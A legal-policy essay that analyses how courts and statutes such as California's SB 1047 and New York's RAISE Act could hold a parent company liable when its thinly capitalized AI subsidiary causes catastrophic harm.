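Courts weigh several factors to decide whether two companies are really separate, and no single factor decides a case. California's factors include mixing the companies' money, sharing offices and employees, neglecting formalities such as board meetings, and giving the subsidiary too little capital. New York courts also consider how much discretion the subsidiary has and whether the group treats it as an independent profit centre, according to Real Estate In-Depth's *LLCs and Corporations*.

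Some factors are much stronger evidence for piercing the veil than others. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, analysed 1,583 reported decisions and found that courts pierced in 81% of the cases where they mentioned shared business activities, but in only 43% of those where they mentioned shared directors. Shared directors are weak evidence because almost every parent appoints some of its own people to a subsidiary's board.

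### Ten taxi companies in New York

Splitting a taxi fleet among many small companies, a practice Che and Spier described in the 1990s, was already common decades earlier. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co.* (1958), a New York trial court inferred that one family had formed 150 two-cab companies to limit what it would owe after an accident.

The leading case began when a taxi hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton allegedly held shares. Each company had two cabs and apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. Walkovszky sued Carlton personally, alleging that all ten companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and a garage.

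In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton. Judge Fuld held that a company's low assets and minimum insurance were not enough to make its shareholders liable. Otherwise, he reasoned, thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would also lose their protection from personal liability. He said that if the $10,000 insurance minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. To sue Carlton personally, Walkovszky had to allege specific facts showing that Carlton was really running the business for himself, for instance by moving personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him.

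Judge Keating dissented, writing that Carlton had deliberately undercapitalized the companies from the start and continually drained their income. He thought the legislature had set a low insurance minimum for drivers who could not afford more, and had not meant to protect a profitable fleet. In 1968 the courts let Walkovszky's amended complaint proceed (*Walkovszky v. Carlton*), although a dissenting judge thought the new allegations were still vague.

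P's position differs from Carlton's because P is a company. Fuld accepted that a larger business could be liable when the company that caused the harm was only a fragment of it. He described an earlier case in which the court held a company called Terminal liable for an accident involving an affiliated company's cab. Terminal had its name on the cabs and serviced, inspected and dispatched them. If P put its brand on S's model, ran it in P's data centres and decided which customers could use it, the victims could make a similar argument.

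### An empty company in California

California's courts have given more weight to thin capitalization. In 1954 a girl drowned in a public swimming pool that the Seminole Hot Springs Corporation leased and ran. Her parents won $10,000 from Seminole, which had never had any substantial assets, and then sued its lawyer, Cavaney. He was also a director, the secretary and the treasurer, and was to receive a third of the shares.

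In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), Justice Traynor listed several situations in which owners are personally liable, including when they provide inadequate capital and actively participate in running the company. Seminole, the company in the case, had trifling capital compared with its business and risks. There was also enough evidence that Cavaney had participated in running it, partly because the company had kept its records in his office. Traynor rejected the argument that the doctrine covers only contract debts.

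S's victims could use the same argument if P's executives helped run S. But S has $0.5 billion, whereas Seminole had almost nothing. Clum (1957) noted in *Corporations* that in an earlier California case about a car dealer, inadequate capital was enough to pierce the veil only in combination with the company's failure to issue any stock.

The girl's parents still lost the appeal because Cavaney had not been a party to their suit against Seminole, so his estate was entitled to relitigate the company's negligence and the amount of damages. S's victims should therefore sue P and S together. If they sued S first, P could relitigate those issues unless it had controlled S's defence, and paying for the defence would not alone count as control.

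### A parent and its gold mine

*Sonora Diamond* is closer to the facts of P and S. A school district sold land to Sonora Mining, a wholly owned subsidiary of Sonora Diamond, for $2 million plus $4 million over 20 years. The subsidiary ran a gold mine there, lost $52.5 million and stopped paying.

Diamond lent the subsidiary about $45 million without interest, security or a written agreement. The two companies shared some directors and officers, and one of Diamond's vice presidents kept the subsidiary's books for part of the time. But the subsidiary had its own board, bank accounts and employees, and Diamond did not mix its money with the subsidiary's.

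The appeal court refused to treat Diamond and the mine as one company. DiBiaso called alter ego an extreme remedy that courts use sparingly, and wrote that a creditor who cannot collect a debt must also show conduct amounting to bad faith. Diamond had given the mine adequate capital at the start and kept lending to it, and the mine failed because of low gold prices, poor ore and high costs.

The school district also argued that the subsidiary was Diamond's agent. Under the court's test, a subsidiary is its parent's agent only if the parent goes beyond setting general policy and takes over the subsidiary's day-to-day operations. The ARCH Act's test of day-to-day managerial authority is similar, so in California it might add little to a victim's existing rights against a hands-off parent.

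*Sonora Diamond* was a contract case, and the court decided only whether Diamond had to answer the suit in California. The school district knew it was dealing with a subsidiary. It first asked for a claim on the land as security, then accepted a royalty on the gold instead. A court might have more sympathy for people who never had a chance to bargain, but they would still have to show more than an unpaid judgment.

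### Delaware law and the choice of state

Delaware's courts also consider whether a company had enough capital, but they require fraud or a similar injustice in the way its owner used the corporate form. Neither the harm S's model caused nor S's inability to pay for it would normally meet this requirement. Thin capitalization therefore helps victims most in California, where it can be half of a successful case, and least in Delaware.

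P can influence which state's test applies, because courts often use the law of the state where the company is incorporated. The Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American rules, recommends this for shareholders' liability to a company's creditors, except where the result would offend a strong local public policy. P chooses where to incorporate S and can later move it to another state, without any say from S's future victims. If S is a Delaware company and its model injures people in California, a California judge might apply Delaware's test, and the victims would lose their best argument from *Minton*.

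The rule is not certain to apply. It is usually meant to govern disputes between a company's shareholders and managers, and as Thompson explains, some states have applied their own law to protect residents. For example, a Wisconsin court held that a state law making shareholders liable for unpaid wages applied to a company from another state, although a New York court had refused to do the same under a similar law. A legislature that wants its own veil-piercing rules to protect its residents should therefore state explicitly that they apply to companies from other states.

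Texas protects shareholders more than most states do. Its statute requires proof of actual fraud before a court can pierce the veil over a contract debt. The Texas Business Court recently dismissed such a claim over a failed $29 million deal, according to SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard*. The fraud requirement would help P less against people injured by S's model, because they have no contract with S.

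Even if the victims cannot avoid Delaware law, they may prefer to sue in California, because the test leaves a judge plenty of discretion and a California judge may be more used to piercing the veil.

### What the case studies found

Thompson's study covered decisions up to 1985 and remains the usual starting point. These are some of its results:

| Group of cases | Number of cases | Share in which the court pierced |
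|---|---|---|
| All | 1,583 | 40% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 42% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 31% |
| Individual owners | 786 | 43% |
| Corporate owners and affiliates | 637 | 37% |
| Parent sued over a subsidiary | 386 | 37% |
| California law | 89 | 45% |
| New York law | 212 | 35% |
| Delaware law | 11 | 0% |

The state figures are based on too few cases to show that the law differs between states. The gap between contract and tort surprised many lawyers, who had expected courts to pierce the veil more readily for accident victims than for creditors who had chosen to deal with the company.

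*Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) found instead that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims, using a larger sample of 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006. Oh treated fraud as a separate category, whereas Thompson counted a misrepresentation made during a deal as a contract case. This may explain part of the difference, but Thompson still found a higher rate for contract claims after removing those cases. Both studies found that courts pierce more often to reach individuals than to reach other companies in a group, which is unfavorable to S's victims.

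Overall rates also vary between studies. Oh found 48.5% and John Matheson found 31.9%, according to FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) combined the studies that followed Thompson's and found no significant downward trend.

In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, Barnard and Oh used machine learning to classify another 16,202 opinions. They found that capital and formalities both matter, though an automated study from 2014 had explained piercing without reference to either. They also found that combinations of words and phrases predicted the results better than any traditional factor did. They still think the doctrine lacks coherence.

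Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, is more positive. Gevurtz examined over 300 recent decisions in favour of piercing and concluded that in about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken the company's assets. This is a good answer to critics who call the decisions irrational, but it also means that a parent company that does neither has less reason to fear piercing.

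These rates come from decided cases, which are an unusual sample of disputes, so they do not measure the chance that P would have to pay. Suppose that 100 subsidiaries cannot pay their victims. In 80 cases the parent has kept everything in order, so no lawyer wants to sue it. In another 10 the parent settles because the evidence against it is so strong. Courts decide the remaining 10 and pierce the veil in 4 of them. The published rate would be 40%, although only 4 of the 100 groups of victims won a judgment against the parent and another 10 got a settlement.

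Settlements also make it hard to detect changes in the law. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* explains that if a new precedent helps plaintiffs, defendants may settle more of their weak cases, so judges see a different mix of disputes before and after the ruling. The veil-piercing rate could therefore stay near 40% even if the law had become much tougher on parent companies.

### A well-run AI subsidiary

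Suppose P has followed its lawyers' advice. S has its own board with some independent directors, keeps its own books, employs its own researchers and pays P a market price for chips. It has $500 million in assets and $250 million of liability insurance, so it can pay $750 million, or just under 4% of the harm.

Almost every factor on the courts' lists favours P. The exception is capital, because the parties would disagree about how much is adequate. With a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe, S's expected harm is $200 million a year. P would say that S had enough capital to cover almost four years of that. The victims would reply that a company needs enough capital for the year when the accident happens. The leading cases do not settle this, since Seminole had almost no capital and Diamond's subsidiary failed for ordinary business reasons.

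Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in 9 of the 12 tort cases where they noted inadequate capital. This is only weakly encouraging for victims, because 12 cases are very few and judges may be more likely to call a company undercapitalized when they have already decided to pierce.

The victims would also have to show an inequitable result or a wrong. Their best argument may be that P used S to get around the strict liability statute, since California courts recognize circumventing a statute as an improper use of a company. In *Walkovszky*, Keating relied on a similar argument from the Supreme Court case *Anderson v. Abbott*. At the time, federal law required a failed bank's shareholders to pay an extra sum toward its debts. Some shareholders had exchanged their bank shares for shares in a holding company that could not pay, and the Court held them liable even though they had acted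 in good faith.

P could reasonably answer that the banking law expressly made shareholders liable, whereas an AI statute that makes only "the developer" liable shows no clear intention to reach the developer's owner. A legislature could remove most of this doubt with an express clause, such as the one in SB 1047.

The victims would have a better chance if P took money out of S. A New York appeal court ruled in 2025 that plaintiffs can proceed if they allege that a parent diverted a company's funds to make it judgment-proof, or dissolved it without appropriate reserves. They do not have to allege fraud, according to the summary of the decision in *Piercing the corporate veil* (2025). The same court held in September 2026 that plaintiffs who claim domination must make specific allegations about the wrongs that resulted (New York Appellate Digest, 2026). If P transferred S's revenue to itself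 every Friday, bank records could supply those details. If P gave S $0.5 billion at the start and left it there, P would probably win in all three states.

T would be even harder to reach than P if it had taken no part in the training. California's single-enterprise doctrine applies much the same two-part test to sister companies, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Using the Single-Enterprise Doctrine to hold sister corporations liable*. A plaintiff who did reach T would find only $0.5 billion.

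### Whether piercing should be rare

Defenders of a strict test usually emphasize the benefits of limited liability for investment. As Thompson explains, it makes shares easier to trade and lets investors spread their money across many companies, because the wealth of the other shareholders does not matter. None of the decisions in Thompson's study pierced the veil of a public company.

This argument is much weaker for a wholly owned subsidiary. If P had to pay S's debts, P's own shareholders would still lose no more than they had invested. But P might be less willing to fund a risky project or buy a small laboratory if it could not predict how much it might owe.

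A broad test could also discourage parent companies from helping their subsidiaries. If Diamond's $45 million in loans had counted as evidence against it, other parents would have a reason to abandon struggling subsidiaries sooner. P might likewise hesitate to pay for S's safety research if doing so made the two companies look less separate.

The vagueness of the present test has some value, because lawyers would find it easier to plan around a precise one. But it also makes the threat of piercing too weak to deter a parent like P. When P decides whether S should buy the $50 million precaution, which halves the 1% yearly risk, it must consider the probability $q$ that a court will pierce the veil. Leaving the insurance aside, the group's expected loss after a catastrophe, in billions of dollars, is:

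$$0.5 + 19.5q$$

The precaution pays for itself only if this sum is at least $10 billion, which requires $q$ to be about 49% or more. Even if P accepted Thompson's 40% without adjustment, the precaution would save the group only $41.5 million a year. A board that feared a rare $20 billion judgment more than its average cost would justify might still buy the precaution, but P could reduce $q$ instead of reducing the risk of catastrophe.

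Suppose that lawyers, separate offices and independent directors cost $5 million a year and reduce the chance that a court pierces the veil from 40% to 10%. This would save P $58.5 million a year in expected liability. P would therefore gain more from keeping S formally separate than from making the model safer, and would spend a tenth as much.

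## Statutory clauses aimed at structures built to avoid liability

P gains from keeping S formally separate because the ordinary test for piercing the veil depends heavily on how the two companies deal with each other. A clause in California's SB 1047 depended instead on motive. If affiliated companies had built their structure to escape liability, a court would have had to make all of them pay. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court applied the clause. But New York legislators copied it almost word for word in 2025, and it is an obvious starting point for drafting a liability bill now.

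### What the clause required

Under the California Legislature's final text, a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated entities jointly and severally liable if it concludes both that the entities, in developing the corporate structure among them, took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that, as a result, the structure would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief.

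Because the clause used the word "shall", courts would have had to disregard corporate formalities when its conditions were met, whereas ordinary veil piercing leaves the judge a good deal of discretion. Acheson, Chou and Epstein, in *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval*, told businesses that courts "may" do so, which understates the clause. Judges would still have had some discretion, because deciding whether a company acted "unreasonably" takes much the same judgment as deciding whether a result is inequitable.

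The state did not have to prove fraud, or that P and S were in fact one company. S could have had independent directors, its own books and an office in another city, and P would still have been liable if it had set S up that way to escape paying. The $5 million a year that P spends on keeping S separate would have bought much less protection. But the state had to prove P's purpose, which the ordinary test does not always require.

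The bill's main list of definitions does not include "affiliated entities". A court would probably have borrowed the definition in California's Corporations Code, which treats companies as affiliated if one controls the other or a third controls both. That definition covers P, S and T, but may not cover J, the half-owned joint venture. The word "entities" also suggests that the clause did not apply to individuals, so a founder who personally owned a thinly capitalized laboratory would have faced only ordinary veil piercing.

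The steps had to be part of developing the corporate structure. Forming S and setting its initial capital both qualify. Taking money out of S later might not, because a dividend doesn't change the structure. T could also have argued that it took no steps, because P's board made every decision before T existed.

The hardest words to apply are "purposely and unreasonably". Almost everyone who forms a subsidiary means to limit liability, and California law accepts this. Adishian Law Group's *The "Alter-Ego" Theory* quotes the court's statement in *Las Palmas Associates v. Las Palmas Center Associates* that owners may incorporate a business "for the very purpose of shielding them from its liabilities". The word "unreasonably" therefore had to distinguish P from ordinary parent companies, but the bill did not explain how. A court might have compared S's capital with the harm its model could foreseeably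 cause, asked whether S had any business reason to exist, or considered whether P had turned down affordable insurance.

The second conclusion is easier to reach when S has $0.5 billion and owes $20 billion. The clause also covered injunctions, which matters if S runs the model but T owns the weights, because an order against S alone might not stop T from releasing a copy. But the clause applied only if the avoidance steps caused the problem. If P had bought S as a struggling start-up and left its finances alone, S's inability to pay would not have resulted from anything P did.

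### The limits on who could use it

A court had to apply the clause "to the maximum extent allowed by law". The phrase encourages courts to apply the clause broadly but leaves other legal limits in place. A California court would still have needed jurisdiction over P, and federal bankruptcy law would still have applied if S became insolvent. P might also have argued that "law" includes the ordinary rules on veil piercing, although a court would probably have rejected that reading because it would leave the clause with almost no effect.

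Only the Attorney General could have used the clause, since it protected recovery "under this section" and nobody else could sue under that section. A family injured by S's model could have brought an ordinary tort claim, but to collect from P it would have had to pierce the corporate veil under the usual rules. The bill let the Attorney General recover monetary damages without specifying who would receive them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version, described them as damages "to persons aggrieved". A liability law that lets victims sue should also let them use a clause like this.

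The clause also would have applied only after the state showed that a developer had broken the bill's rules. It would not have helped against a split run if neither S nor T counted as a developer, because there would have been no liability for the structure to frustrate. The bill addressed that problem with its "acting in concert" definition. Calvin's overview of the August 2024 amendments, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said that common-law standards would stop people from coordinating fine-tuning runs to evade the threshold. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, did not identify those standards. A drafter who had already written an express rule against evasive corporate structures could also have written one against evasive training runs.

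### S and T, formed for two different reasons

If S and T acted in concert, their model was covered, and they failed to take the reasonable care the bill required, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $15 million on the earlier figures. S and T could easily have paid that, so the clause matters because of the $20 billion in damages.

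In the first scenario, P formed S and T in 2019 for tax reasons, before the group did any AI work. In 2026, P gave them the training project because they already employed suitable engineers. The Attorney General can prove that S and T cannot pay, but not that P developed the structure to avoid liability. The state's best argument is that P was still developing the structure in 2026, when it chose to hand over a dangerous project without adding any capital. P would reply that leaving the subsidiaries' capital unchanged is not a "step". P would probably win, and the state would collect at most $1 billion.

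In the second version, P trained all its earlier models itself. Its general counsel then warns the board that the next model could expose the group to enormous damages. Within three months, P forms S and T, moves the researchers into them and gives each $0.5 billion. This is close to the conduct the drafters had in mind. If the state can prove these facts, P owes the full $20 billion.

P could still argue that it wanted to offer researchers shares in a smaller company or attract outside investors. The clause did not specify whether avoiding liability had to be the only purpose, the main one or one of several. P could also claim that $0.5 billion was reasonable because independent laboratories of the same size held no more.

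Proof would be difficult too, because the general counsel's warning is normally privileged, so P can refuse to disclose it. California's Evidence Code does not let a judge or jury draw an inference from that refusal. The privilege has an exception for clients who use a lawyer to commit fraud, but forming a subsidiary is lawful. The state would have to rely on the timing and on whatever P's executives wrote outside privileged conversations, such as a finance department's slide comparing what the group would lose with and without S, though a careful company might not write one.

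The victims' losses are the same in both versions, but P's incentive to make the model safer differs because it depends on how likely P thinks the state is to prove P's purpose. In the simpler case where S does all the training, $q$ is now the chance that a court applies the clause. If $q$ is 70%, the $50 million precaution saves the group about $71 million a year in expected liability, so P buys it. If P's lawyers reduce $q$ to 20% by keeping the real reasons off paper and adding a plausible business case, the saving falls to $22 million and P doesn't buy the precaution.

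### The clause's history

The bill's version of 20 March 2024 already addressed what the California Senate Judiciary Committee called "potential corporate shell games". By the committee's account, that version had both conditions, but they were easier to satisfy. It was enough that "steps were taken", by anyone, and the steps did not have to cause the state's difficulty in recovering the money. However, the committee mentioned only penalties and injunctions, not damages, as the remedies that the structure had to frustrate.

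The final text therefore helped the state by adding damages, but hurt it by requiring causation and requiring that the affiliated entities themselves took the steps. Under the March wording, T could not have escaped by pointing out that P made all the decisions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between 5 June and 22 August. Calvin's list of the August changes does not mention the clause.

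Opponents criticized the bill's liability provisions but seem to have paid little attention to the corporate structure clause. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's trade association, objected to compliance costs, unclear standards and possible prison sentences. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) described how the bill would create new civil liability, listing the audits, the lack of agreed safety benchmarks and the size of the penalties. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of the California Chamber of Commerce's position, objected that developers would be held responsible for models other people built from theirs. Neither the trade association nor the Chamber mentioned the corporate structure clause, and it is not on Andreessen Horowitz's list of new liabilities or among the four most significant misrepresentations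 of the bill that Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* identified.

Anthropic (2024) asked for many changes in July 2024, some as small as extending the incident-reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, but it did not ask for the clause to be removed. It wanted the state to stop prescribing safety measures and focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Liability is the main deterrent under that approach, so the law needs some way to stop a company from making itself unable to pay.

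The lack of objections doesn't mean the industry accepted the clause, since companies may have expected it to apply rarely or preferred to attack parts of the bill that would cost them money every year. Newsom's veto message did not mention the clause either.

SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Such a clause would add little, since a laboratory that can train a frontier model can normally pay a $1 million penalty without its parent's help.

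New York followed a similar path more quickly. The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from 27 March 2025, contained the clause with only trivial changes. Print A, the first amended version, kept it. Print B, the next version, dropped both the clause and a ban on contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act without the clause on 19 December 2025, the date given in DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025).

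The New York clause would have achieved less than California's even if it had survived. It referred to recovery of "penalties, damages, or injunctive relief", but the section it protected did not let the Attorney General recover damages. The drafters had apparently copied the clause without the remedy that made it valuable. The first print capped the main penalty at 5% of the developer's compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. If S had spent $153 million on compute, it would have owed at most about $8 million for a first violation and $23 million for a later one. Print A replaced the percentages with limits of $10 million and $30 million. S could have paid any of these sums, so its structure would not have frustrated recovery of a penalty.

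### Purpose tests in mergers, cash reporting and tax

Other areas of American law have long dealt with people who arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold. One of the broadest provisions is in the merger notification rules, which disregard any transaction or "other device" that a company uses "for the purpose of avoiding" its duty to notify the antitrust agencies, and apply the law to the substance of the transaction.

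The rules give the example of two companies planning a joint venture. One sets up a nearly empty subsidiary and sells half of the subsidiary's shares to the other for $1,500. Both companies then put in the venture's actual funding, so each transaction on its own appears exempt from notification. Because the sequence seems designed to avoid the law, the rules treat it as a single joint venture.

In *United States v. Sara Lee Corp.* (1996), the government accused Sara Lee of failing to give notice before buying a group of shoe-polish brands and of arranging the deal to avoid the notice requirement. The company paid $3.1 million to settle. Settlements like this show that the government is willing to enforce the rule, but they leave few court decisions on how much proof of purpose the government needs.

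A similar provision would suit split training runs better than SB 1047's clause does. If P divided a run between S and T to keep each part below 10^26 operations, a court would treat the work as one run. This would also be proportionate, because P would face only the law that would have applied to an undivided run.

Cash reporting law shows that a test based on a person's state of mind can fail even when the person's purpose is obvious. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" those reports. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a debt. When he learned that a payment above $10,000 would lead to a report, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction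 by five votes to four because the statute punished only "willful" violations and the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal.

Congress removed that requirement within months, which made the offence much easier to prove. The Internal Revenue Service then seized bank accounts largely because of repeated deposits just below $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 278 such investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. Some of the owners may still have meant to avoid the reports, but others had ordinary reasons for making small deposits, such as insurance that covered only a limited amount of cash. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

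An AI group would leave less of a pattern than a shopkeeper, who may make a hundred suspicious deposits, because P forms its subsidiary S only once. A series of training runs that all stopped at 9.9×10^25 operations would be more revealing, though P could say that it was complying with the threshold the law set.

Tax law has the rule most favourable to the government. Since 2010, the Internal Revenue Code has treated a transaction as having economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a "substantial purpose" other than reducing that tax. The government wins if either condition is not met.

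The doctrine grew out of cases such as *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell some shares that her company owned and keep the proceeds, but taking the shares directly would have been taxed as a dividend. She formed a second company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it a few days later. She sold the shares as soon as she received them and reported only a capital gain. Every step followed the letter of the rules on corporate reorganizations. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had done no business and existed only to pass the shares to her.

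SB 1047 had roughly the opposite structure, since the state had to prove both a bad purpose and a bad effect. A liability clause modelled on the tax rule would treat P and S as separate only if, leaving liability aside, S changed the group's business in some meaningful way and P had a substantial reason for forming it. S would do better than Gregory's company, because it has employees and trains a real model. The test is good at identifying companies that do no real business, but a thinly capitalized company can be very active. P would probably pass if it had formed S for tax reasons, even though S had far too little capital.

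### Purpose or objective facts

The alternative is an objective test, which would make P liable if it controlled S and S had too little capital, whatever P's reasons. This is much easier to prove. The state would need S's accounts and ownership records, which any large company keeps, and an estimate of the harm S could foreseeably cause, though that estimate would be open to dispute.

An objective test also applies to parents that never tried to avoid liability. If P buys a small laboratory with $0.5 billion and leaves it alone, P becomes liable for everything the laboratory does. That is unfair if the liability is a punishment for evasion, but not if its purpose is to make whoever controls a dangerous project pay for the risk, because P's reasons for owning the laboratory are then irrelevant. In Shavell's model, a company's care depends on what it stands to lose, so a parent that owns a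 subsidiary for innocent tax reasons has the same weak incentive to take care as one that owns it to avoid liability.

Purpose is therefore the wrong thing to measure if the aim is safety. But requiring proof of purpose helps protect investors and parent companies that a purely objective test might cover by mistake. A legislature could keep much of that protection by presuming the purpose from objective facts and letting P prove otherwise.

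For example, the law might presume that a parent structured its group to avoid liability if the parent controls a frontier developer whose capital and insurance total less than $10 billion, the amount S would need at stake for the precaution to be worth its cost. P could rebut the presumption by showing that it had a real business reason for putting the work in S and that S's capital was reasonable for the risk. Because P would have to show both, an old tax memorandum would not be enough on its own.

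Tax regulations already use a presumption of this kind. If a partner transfers property to a partnership and receives money from it within two years, the rules presume that the partner sold the property, unless the facts clearly establish otherwise. Beyond two years, the presumption reverses. A liability law could similarly give a parent company perhaps a year after buying a small laboratory to add capital or insurance before the presumption applied.

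| Situation | Purpose test, as in SB 1047 | Objective test | Presumption that P can rebut |
|---|---|---|---|
| S formed for tax reasons and later given AI work | P probably not liable | P liable | P liable unless it can also justify S's low capital |
| S formed after counsel's warning | P liable if the state can prove its purpose | P liable | P very probably liable |
| Small laboratory that P bought six months ago | P probably not liable | P liable | P not yet liable, given a year to add capital |
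| S formed to limit liability, but with $30 billion | P not liable, because S can pay | P not liable | P not liable |

Under SB 1047's clause, a missing document hurts the state's case. The presumption would also shift that disadvantage to P, because P would have to explain itself. P could still keep its lawyer's warning confidential, but if it used selected legal advice to prove its good intentions, it would risk having to disclose the rest.

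California law distinguishes between presumptions that only require the other side to produce some evidence and those that require it to prove its case. The first kind would disappear as soon as P's finance director testified to an innocent motive, so the statute should specify the second. Legislators should also choose the dollar figure carefully, because P could give S exactly that much and escape, even if the amount were too low to make S more careful.

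### States that are narrowing veil piercing

Some legislatures have instead moved to make it harder to hold a company's owners liable for its debts. Louisiana did so with Act 277 of 2024, and the Ohio Senate has passed S.B. 146, which would limit veil-piercing claims by governments.

Supporters of such limits can fairly argue that a parent should know in advance which debts it may have to pay, and that a government with a large claim will always be tempted to look for the richest company in the group. But Ohio's approach would particularly weaken a law like SB 1047, which let only the Attorney General use its corporate structure clause. If a state limits its government's claims against parents and gives private victims no special claim, P may be less exposed to liability than under the ordinary test.

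P might also benefit from these laws by incorporating S in another state with a narrow veil-piercing rule. SB 1047's phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by law" did not specify which state's law sets the maximum. A new clause should specify this and state that the clause overrides the enacting state's general rules on veil piercing.

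## Making parents and affiliates liable without piercing the veil

Veil piercing and SB 1047's clause both require a reason to collect a subsidiary's debt from its parent. A statute can remove that requirement by making the parent directly liable. American environmental law does this when the parent ran the polluting site, and American pension law does it when the parent simply owns enough of the subsidiary.

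### When a parent runs the dangerous activity itself

Under Superfund, anyone who operates a polluting facility has to pay to clean it up. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court considered when a parent company counts as operating a facility that its subsidiary owns.

CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, formed a subsidiary in 1965 to buy a chemical business near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant was already polluting the ground and kept polluting it. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt in 1977. State officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums on the land. The trial judge held CPC liable, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's board and filled senior jobs there with its own people.

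The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) explains that the decision left two ways to hold a parent liable. The government can pierce the veil, or it can show that the parent operated the facility itself and didn't just control the company that owned it. The Court defined an operator as a party that manages or directs work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules.

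Some executives worked for both companies, and the Court presumed that they acted for the subsidiary when they did its work. That presumption weakens as their conduct departs from normal corporate practice and is weakest when an act hurts the subsidiary but helps the parent. Suppose P's chief scientist sits on S's board and orders S to skip a month of safety tests so that P can beat a rival's announcement. A court could well attribute that order to P.

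CPC's bigger problem was its environmental director, G.R.D. Williams, who had no job at the subsidiary but told it how to respond to regulators. The Court sent the case back to examine Williams's role more closely, and the trial court later decided that CPC had not operated the plant.

A big advantage of direct liability over veil piercing is that corporate formalities don't matter. The Court quoted a scholar's example of a parent that keeps perfect records and gives its subsidiary enough capital, but supervises the disposal of hazardous waste every day. That parent should be liable, and P's spending on separate offices and independent directors would not protect it either. Even so, the ruling favoured parents more than the broader tests it replaced, and Akey and Appel studied the effects of that change.

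The Court also said that a parent does not become an operator by monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its finances and capital budget, or setting general policies. This rule would protect P too much, because the budget for a training run largely determines how powerful the model will be. If P approves $153 million for chips, it approves a run of about 1.1×10^26 operations, yet it could call this ordinary financial supervision.

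A liability statute could define operating a training program as making the final decision on any of the following:

- the size of a training run
- what the developer trains the model to do
- which safety tests the model must pass
- how the developer protects the weights
- whether to release the model

One such decision would be enough, even if P lacked the day-to-day authority that the ARCH Act requires. The definition should exclude orders to stop, delay or test further. P's safety team could then block a release without making P liable, but P would be liable if it ordered a release over the objections of S's engineers.

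Victims would still have to find out who made the decision, and a parent that really left everything to S would owe nothing.

### Liability by ownership: the pension rule

Federal pension law can make a parent liable regardless of what it did. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) treats all businesses under common control as a single employer. If a company ends a pension plan that cannot pay the promised benefits, every member of its group is jointly and severally liable for the shortfall. A similar rule applies when a company leaves a plan it shares with other employers and owes part of the plan's deficit.

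A parent and subsidiary generally belong to the same group if the parent holds at least 80% of the subsidiary's votes or share value. If subsidiary S left its pension plan $20 million short, its parent P and T, another company in the group, would automatically owe the money. It is a little odd that P is better protected from liability when S causes $20 billion of harm to strangers.

The difference has a practical reason. Actuaries can estimate a pension deficit before anyone buys the company, so the buyer can deduct it from the price. Nobody can estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe nearly as well. But that uncertainty is also a reason to put the risk on P, which can inspect S's work, rather than on victims, who can't.

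The rule's weak point is its fixed 80% threshold. In 2007 two funds run by the private equity firm Sun Capital bought a metals company called Scott Brass, one taking 70% and the other 30%. The company soon went bankrupt, owing about $4.5 million to a Teamsters pension plan, but neither fund owned 80% of it.

ERISA requires courts to disregard a transaction if a principal purpose was to avoid this kind of debt. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that the clause did not help the pension plan, because disregarding the 70/30 split would not have given either fund 80% unless the court invented a purchase. In 2019 it also refused to treat the funds as a partnership that owned the whole company. A liability statute with an ownership threshold should therefore combine all stakes under the same management, even if it also has a clause about motive.

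### The European presumption

European competition law uses ownership as evidence of control. The European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009) concerned a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin for animal feed. Akzo Nobel, the holding company of a Dutch chemicals group, had not taken part, but it wholly owned four subsidiaries that the European Commission held responsible. The Commission fined the five companies €20.99 million, jointly and severally.

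EU competition rules apply to an "undertaking", meaning an economic unit that can include several companies. When a parent owns all of a subsidiary, EU courts presume that it exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary and that the two form one undertaking. The parent can rebut this by proving that the subsidiary acts independently on the market. Courts consider all the economic, organisational and legal ties between the two companies, not just who sets prices.

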